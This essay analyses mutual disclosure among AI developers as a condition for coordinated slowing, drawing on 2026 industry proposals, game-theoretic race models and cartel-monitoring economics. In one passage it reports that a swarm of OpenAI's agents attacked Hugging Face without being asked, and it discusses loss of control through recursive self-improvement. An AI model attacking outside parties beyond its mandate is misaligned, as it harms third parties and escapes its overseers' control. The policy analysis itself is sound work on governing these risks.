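# Mutual disclosure among AI developers as a precondition for coordinated slowing

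## What is mutual disclosure, and why is it being proposed?

Under mutual disclosure, each AI developer reveals agreed facts about its work on condition that its rivals do the same. These might include when it starts building its next model, how much computing power it uses and how well the model performs. The idea drew attention in 2026 because the heads of several leading companies began to say that AI was advancing faster than safety work could keep up, and that competition kept any one of them from slowing down alone.

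In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Their example was a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position cannot tell whether its caution gives everyone more time or only gives its rivals a few weeks' advantage.

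A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It makes each model in a training run, one continuous process of fitting the model to data, whose first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Compute means either the computation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the chips that supply it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach its present capability, and leads are short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the leading American companies "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least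 6 weeks*.

Slowing means deliberately reducing the rate at which a developer's most capable models improve. A pause is the extreme case. The 2026 proposals call slowing "pacing". Amodei supports slowing but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

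An outsider with enough access can see whether a large training run is under way, but to tell whether a company has slowed, they also need some idea of how fast it would have gone otherwise. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company moving at that speed could delay a training run by some weeks and still advance faster than it did in 2025.

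### Disclosure, verification and commitment

Suppose company A tells company B that it has postponed its next pretraining run until January. This disclosure may be false, or it may be true but incomplete, since A may be running smaller experiments that recover part of the lost time. If an outside inspector checks the records of A's data centres and confirms that no large run is under way, B has verification, which is evidence that A does not fully control. Neither disclosure nor verification obliges B to do anything. B may also have made a commitment, such as a promise to hold back its own run once the inspector reported. Without one, B is free to use the news to try to get ahead.

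It also matters who receives the information. A company can publish it to everyone, including rivals that reveal nothing in return. It can share it only with the other participants, but giving competitors commercially sensitive information raises competition law issues. Or it can use a trusted third party that receives confidential information from several developers and reports only agreed conclusions, such as that every member stayed under a limit. The closest equivalent in the 2026 proposals is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer.

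### The proposals of 2026

The sequence begins on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. They worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement, and they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. A meaningful slowdown, they argued, would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If systems for this existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. One laboratory could stop on its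 own, but they thought this would accomplish much less because it would change which laboratory is in front.

Of all the 2026 texts, this one ties slowing most directly to being able to see what rivals are doing. But it states only an expectation, which depends on systems that nobody had built. There is some reason to treat that expectation with caution. Quartz's report on the essay cited a Bloomberg story that Anthropic had retreated from a promise to stop development if things turned dangerous. The company attributed the change to a regulatory climate that favoured national competitiveness.

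*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has been signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Its only request is that Washington back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement does not bind any company. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

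On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said that OpenAI would work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The commitment to slow or stop depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk, not on what its rivals are doing.

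Amodei published his plan three days later. Two things had changed his mind, he wrote. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an outside AI company that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can confirm it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
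2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This was a proposal to others, and Amodei warned that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, also a proposal, with the difficulty of verifying compliance openly acknowledged.

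Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, so the step that Anthropic took alone lays the groundwork for the two that require others. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said that OpenAI would take a similar approach to evaluators, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* lists Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis among the essay's other supporters.

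On 21 September, OpenAI asked the United States, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported that each government would decide whether to adopt the standards, which would not be licences or approval requirements. One subject OpenAI listed is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company. This bears directly on disclosure, because two developers who exchange such figures learn little unless they have counted the same thing.

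By 30 November Amodei was focusing mainly on legislation. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. For the fifth element, UA.News reports, he considered two designs. One would cap the compute that companies put into raising capability. The other, which he prefers, would block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic had taken smaller steps on its own, adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period and delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Under the proposed law, companies would have less need to check on their rivals,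 because a regulator would do so and hold everyone to the same rule.

OpenAI's statement followed a few hours later. Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and asked that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Lehane had asked for binding regulation in September, so OpenAI is hardly against state enforcement, but in November it left open who would judge whether a developer had met the standard. The only concrete step OpenAI took was to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how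 well a model predicts the next piece of text.

The firm promises in these documents all concern a company's own conduct. No company promised to slow down once a particular rival had shown that it was slowing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pressed Amodei on a closely related question, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei objects to a pause only because others would carry on, reliable information about what they are doing could remove the objection. If he would object even to a pause that everyone joined, disclosure could at most support milder kinds of slowing.

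### OpenAI's pause in September

In its September pause, OpenAI slowed down without being able to see what its rivals were doing. This was not the company's first pause. In July, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman has also described a "security sprint" in which OpenAI put 25% of its production engineering projects on hold and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

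In their November statement, Altman and Brockman did not say how long the September pause had lasted or whether it was over. A rival who read it learned that OpenAI had stopped something and considered this a real sacrifice, but could not work out how much progress OpenAI had given up. The rival therefore had little basis for deciding whether to match the pause.

Other companies kept going. Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier by 13 October, in Forlini's judgement (*Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that largely reposts other people's material. The models were probably well along before September, so their release does not show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had stopped, but OpenAI had no good way of telling whether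 anyone had.

The episode is also evidence against the strongest form of the case for disclosure. OpenAI slowed down without seeing what its rivals were doing, and so did Anthropic when it postponed its training run. Developers can evidently take short steps of this kind without disclosure. But OpenAI complained about the burden of slowing down, which presumably grows with every week a company holds back.

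### Who has not joined

Meta is the clearest holdout. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that each company should decide its own precautions rather than wait for an industry-wide agreement. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to deal with safety and security concerns, and AP's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety* notes that it did so without asking anyone else to pause. He argues that companies already have incentives to be careful, because people will not use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems do. This argument works fairly well for harm to a company's own customers, but it is less convincing for the danger Amodei has in mind, where the damage could fall on everyone and exceed what any company could pay.

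Zuckerberg does not oppose outside scrutiny, however. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice", as Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reported, and said that Meta had committed most of its compute to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. He added that other laboratories could do the same. Mutual disclosure would cover facts such as how a company divides its compute, for which his rivals must currently take his word. Views within Meta also differ. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and wrote in a personal comment that society might not be ready for how fast AI is advancing.

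Google's position is less clear. Hassabis backed Amodei's September essay and senior Google researchers signed the employees' statement, yet the company kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. The releases do not prove bad faith, because a company can support coordinated pacing and still go full speed until the coordination exists. But they show that rivals can infer little from an endorsement about what a company will do next.

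President Donald Trump has argued against slowing because China might pull ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. His former AI adviser David Sacks says companies should control their own risks, and as early as 2025 accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to write the industry's rules for its own benefit. The administration has still accepted some outside scrutiny. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the second step of Amodei's September plan, agreement among companies on the rate of progress, needs government support where the law prevents such an agreement, and that support would have to come from an administration whose president opposes slowing.

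## Why would a developer need to see its rivals before slowing?

If a developer could see exactly what its rival was doing, whether it slowed down would depend on how it ranked four outcomes: both slow, both race, it races alone, or it slows alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, represents each outcome with a number. The numbers below are invented for illustration and reflect everything a developer cares about, including profit and the danger of an accident.

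| What one developer gains if | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| both slow | 4 | 4 |
| both race | 2 | 2 |
| it races while the rival slows | 3 | 5 |
| it slows while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ in one payoff, which is what a developer gets from racing while its rival slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the developer's best outcome. In the assurance game, it does best when both slow, and it races only if it fears that its rival will.

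### When information is enough

Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow. In the assurance game, slowing brings 4 if the rival slows and nothing if the rival races, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing brings 3 if the rival slows and 2 if the rival races, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means the developer must think its rival is at least two-thirds likely to slow.

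A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to slow as to race will therefore race, since it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from slowing. If an inspector's credible report then raises its estimate that the rival will slow to 90%, it will slow too, since it now expects 3.6 from slowing and 2.9 from racing. The information is enough to change its decision without any threat or payment.

A rival's announcement that it will slow would reassure a developer much less than seeing inside the rival. Even a developer that intends to race wants its rival to slow, because its own payoff is then 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to announce a slowdown even if it doesn't plan to carry one out. Developers therefore need verification even when they would all prefer to slow together. They also need to slow at about the same time, because if each looks inside the other and sees it racing, each will have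 its fears confirmed and keep racing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival slows, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from slowing. Racing gains a developer 1 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races, so nothing it could learn about the rival's plans would change its choice. Information can help only if rivals use it later to respond to a breach, so that racing now reduces a developer's later payoffs.

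### Which game are the developers playing?

Axios called the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that everyone may be safer slowing together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits a stag hunt. The position is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would rather race while its rivals slow than slow with them, which depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

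Several researchers think the danger is great enough that the prisoner's dilemma does not describe the race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to artificial general intelligence raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman describe the race between countries as a trust dilemma, which is much like the assurance game, because racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI more likely.

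*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development, from a full stop to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, holding back is stable and racing flat out is not. In between, either outcome can last, much as in the assurance game, and which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and they would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

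The companies' own statements do not show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A developer in the assurance game would say this, but so would one in the prisoner's dilemma, in the hope of getting its rivals to slow. The developers may also rank the outcomes differently. If one assigns a payoff of 5 where the other assigns a 3, it will race whatever it learns, and the other will race too once it realises this. An agreement that works only in the assurance game is therefore risky, because it depends on what rivals privately want.

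### How quickly must rivals find a breach?

Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each promises to slow for as long as the other does. While both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 4 a month. A developer that breaks it gets 5 a month until its rival finds out, and 2 a month afterwards because both then race.

Two quantities decide whether the breach pays. One is the detection time, T, the number of months between the start of the breach and its discovery. The other is the monthly discount factor, δ, which is how much a gain next month is worth compared with the same gain now. Adding up all future months gives:

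- keeping the promise: 4 / (1 − δ)
- breaking it: (5 − 3δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Restraint holds when 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ^T, or δ^T ≥ 1/3, where δ is the monthly discount factor and T is the number of months rivals take to discover a breach. Rivals must therefore discover a breach within about ten months if δ is 0.9, and within about three if δ is 0.7.

These limits are generous because they assume that the breacher keeps no advantage once its rival responds. If its head start lets it earn 3 a month instead of 2 after discovery, δ^T must be at least one-half, and the ten-month limit falls to six and a half. The limit also includes any time the rival spends confirming the breach or restarting its own work before it can respond. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. When firms can hide their internal models until release, a longer delay lets a breacher build a bigger lead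 before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

A monthly discount factor as low as 0.9 makes sense because the race may end suddenly. If there is a 10% chance each month that it ends, next month's gain has only a 90% chance of arriving, so the factor can be no higher than 0.9. Ordinary impatience would not produce so low a factor. A company that wants a 10% return each year has a monthly factor above 0.99, at which a breach could stay hidden for more than nine years and still not be worthwhile.

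How quickly a breach must be detected depends on how the race ends. The formula assumes that both sides stop gaining, which fits a disaster better than a victory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with simulated AI races, uses a game that allows for both. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. That corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8 a round, which in the formula gives just under five rounds to detect a breach. But the company that has made more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, unless its unsafe choices have made it lose everything. A company that pulls ahead shortly before the end could therefore collect the prize before anyone responded, so detection has to be faster than the formula suggests when one side might win. The limit can be looser when racing makes a disaster more likely, because a company that breaches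 is then likely to bring its own gains to an end sooner.

### Policing an agreement on indirect evidence

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Cartels harm their customers, and competition regulators are wary of the information they exchange. But a cartel member, like a developer that has agreed to slow, can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that policing such an agreement is a problem of information. Members rarely see the prices their rivals actually charge, and even inspecting one another's accounts gives only limited assurance. They have to infer secret price cuts from the customers they lose, although customers also leave for ordinary reasons.

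Stigler showed that a cheat who has to involve many people is easy to catch. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, a firm that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. Cartel members can therefore keep to the agreed price for the many small buyers while secretly undercutting one another for the few large ones. A secret training run is like a sale to a large buyer in that there might be only one, which a small team could keep to itself. But it needs chips, electricity and staff, and, as with many small sales, each of these gives rivals another chance to notice.

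According to Stigler, a cartel that cannot police itself well sets prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that nobody gains much by cheating. Developers that can see little of what their rivals are doing could similarly agree to slow only a little. Better information would let them agree to slow more.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare detecting a cheat to a dice game. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, where chance would suggest 15, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 will conclude that the die is unfair. Developers carry out too few large training runs to gather that much evidence about a rival, and they have to reach a conclusion within the detection time.

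*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how this uncertainty disrupts an agreement to limit production. The firms see only the market price, which falls if one of them produces more than its share but also if demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger level, they will all go back to competing for a fixed period and then resume the agreement. In this model no firm ever cheats, and they all know it, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with them because a firm that expected its rivals to overlook a low price would start to overproduce.

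Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry that checks its prices weekly. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week, the industry has about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. Porter had estimated similar figures for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

Evidence about AI developers would be at least as ambiguous as evidence about cartel members. If a rival's model improves faster than expected, the rival may have secretly done a training run, or its researchers may have found a way to get more capability from the same compute. Developers who retaliate on slight evidence will catch more breaches but also punish more innocent companies. Mistakes would also do more lasting damage than in a cartel. Prices recover after a price war, but ten weeks of mistaken racing would leave both developers with more capable models, which they would be unlikely to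 give up.

For *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas had people play repeated market games and found that the ability to monitor rivals' actions was a key factor in sustaining collusion. This supports the idea that seeing rivals' behaviour helps coordination, but it provides less evidence about whether a developer could monitor its rivals in the first place.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

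The formula above treats the detection limit as fixed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that the limit gets shorter during a pause. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances both through its own research and by copying what the leader has already learned. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but this share falls as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up.

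Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop building more capable models but continue safety research and keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. If both comply, the gap in capability does not change. But a follower that starts a secret programme later in the pause has more compute and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
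|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, before subtracting what it spends on monitoring, 1 from an open race, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers, and 0.6 from waiting while the other country advances. The more the countries spend on monitoring, the more likely they are to find evidence of a breach in a given month. To deter a breach, they need about a 32% chance of finding it before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, they have to spend more to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating, and each would rather race.

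This date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after finding a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. It lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can check that the other is doing it, because this makes cooperation worth more.

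A fixed deadline for detection therefore fails. Suppose inspectors can discover any breach within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, when a secret programme would need twelve months to catch up. But a programme that begins a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, so it can catch up before inspectors find it. Inspectors would have to get faster as compute accumulates. Limiting new chips would presumably help too, though Gan takes the growth of compute as given.

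Rivals that are closer together have even less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring. If the two are level, a secret advance immediately puts the breacher ahead, and monitoring can deter a breach only if a short lead is not decisive. The leading American companies, which Amodei says are a few months apart, look more like these cases than like Gan's main example.

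Gan presents the numbers as illustrative and says that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that evidence of a breach is true and public, which rules out the mistaken retaliation that Green and Porter describe. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first after it restarts, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The dates therefore deserve little weight, but the general result is more robust. As long as compute grows while the most capable models do not improve, a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up.

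### When a developer would slow without disclosure

Some kinds of slowing don't strictly require mutual disclosure. A developer in the assurance game hesitates because its payoff from slowing alone is 0. If that payoff were 2, the same as when both developers race, it would slow whatever it expected its rival to do. A large lead can raise the payoff in this way, because the leader can stop for a time and still be ahead.

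In Gan's main example, the leader can pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and 27% if both do, so the follower's cooperation adds very little in the first year. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced stage removes the danger from the other's programme. If that programme runs to completion anyway, a pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe.

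In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading developer may also stop while its rival races, and wait for safety research or the rival to catch up. It can do this because it sees how far behind the rival is. A real developer has to estimate its lead from its rivals' public releases, which may lag well behind their best internal models. A developer with a large lead can slow without knowing whether its rivals are slowing, but only if it knows it has that lead.

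A legal duty instead makes racing less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be such a duty. But a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught, so if the regulator catches one breach in five, the penalty has to be more than 10. The regulator would therefore need to see clearly what every developer is doing.

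Developers also slow because they fear an accident of their own, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety or security progress was unsatisfactory by January. Constantin adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they were trading about 8% higher on the day of the announcement. A day's trading proves little, but investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss.

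Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he has written of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A developer that concluded AI could not be built safely would not need information about its rivals to decide whether to stop.

Fear of a race can also weaken an agreement, because a developer that considers racing too dangerous cannot convincingly threaten to race if its rival cheats. Gan finds this effect when the payoffs reflect an 80% risk of catastrophe in a race. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of pause, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

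## Can knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

A developer in the assurance game slows once it is confident that its rival will slow too. But inspecting the rival to check may also reveal how good its unreleased models are, which could make the developer speed up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known case for this worry. It models a race to build the first true AI and concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

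### How the model works

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 runs a 25% risk.

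A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Full precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so when µ is large, capability usually decides the race and skimping on precautions rarely helps.

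Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. With two teams, this leads to the following choices, none of which can exceed 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose µ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c / (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses d / e, where d is the gap between them.

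The last rule comes from the weaker team's temptation to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the weaker team can win only by cutting its own to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, whereas staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = d / e, so a leader that took more precautions than this would invite its rival to overtake. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

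| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a developer that tests its own models can't remain ignorant. Mutual disclosure would move developers from the fourth column to the fifth. This would raise the risk by between zero and about eight percentage points in three of the rows and lower it by 14 points in the remaining row.

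Disclosure can do harm in the second row's case. A leader with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If both teams learn that the rival has 1.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If they learn that the rival has 0.5, the leader can take full precautions and the risk disappears. Averaged over all the weaker rivals the leader might face, the risk with disclosure is 33%. The average is higher than 25% because a leader that is already taking full precautions gains no further safety from a wider gap.

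In the third row, disclosure helps because a weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners for fear of a stronger rival, even when its actual rival is weaker still. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when enmity and µ are both low, though their abstract states the conclusion without this exception. Adding competitors can also affect the risk more than disclosure does. With five teams and the values in the second row, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know one another's capabilities.

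### Adding luck to the race

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up, but its competitors are countries and a weaker one can win by luck. The leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

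Disclosing capabilities is the safer policy when luck matters a lot. In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information carries less risk than private information until m reaches about 6, and more risk beyond that, where luck matters less. Two countries that know they are closely matched will cut corners if a small lead is likely to win, but they have little reason to if the outcome is mostly chance. The extra danger from disclosure does not keep growing as luck matters less. With no luck at all, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% at these settings, whether information is public or private.

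Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the bomb would take, and the work became secret and hurried. Frontier developers now improve their models largely by scaling up a familiar process, which suggests that decisiveness is fairly high. If so, exchanging capability figures is becoming more dangerous as the race goes on, which is also when developers most want reassurance.

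The paper's historical cases also show that false information can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would concede. The Americans thought they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union demonstrated a real capability by launching Sputnik, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months.

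These cases make both effects plausible, but they are a few examples chosen to illustrate a model, and some fit it loosely. For instance, the paper classes South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme as a close race, although the country was far behind both superpowers.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version of this work, a wider gap between rivals makes the race riskier when hostility is high.

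### Level, rate and method

Both of the main models deal with a rival's level (how capable its best AI system is, released or not). A disclosure scheme could also reveal a rival's rate (how fast that level is rising) or its method (the training techniques, data and code behind its results). Each would affect a race differently.

Developers who know their rivals' level also know how close the race is, and an experiment suggests that people respond to that knowledge much as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs, choosing each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, and more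 likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose it.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data did not support their two preregistered hypotheses. The experiment also left out the risk of a shared disaster, which might make developers more cautious, because reckless players endangered only themselves. Every player had information about their opponent, so the results do not show whether secrecy would have led to safer play overall.

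The players' response to safe moves is a reason for developers to disclose their rate of development. A developer that learns its rival is keeping to an agreed limit gets the reassurance it needs in the assurance game, without learning which of them is ahead. News that the rival is breaking the limit will be alarming, but an agreement to slow cannot work unless developers find out about violations.

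Even so, a little more information about the rate can make things worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Both eventually stop if the delay is short enough, but they may race until disaster if it is long. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a reckless type that never stops. In that case, when trust is intermediate, moderately faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because waiting has become less risky. The firms may then lose the chance to stop early, and they regain it only when detection becomes faster still.

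Sharing methods can spread capability. In the second row of the table, a leader at 1.5 with a rival at 0.5 can take full precautions. If the leader's methods leak and lift the rival to 1.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A disclosure scheme that revealed methods could similarly speed up a lagging developer, but with the leader's cooperation.

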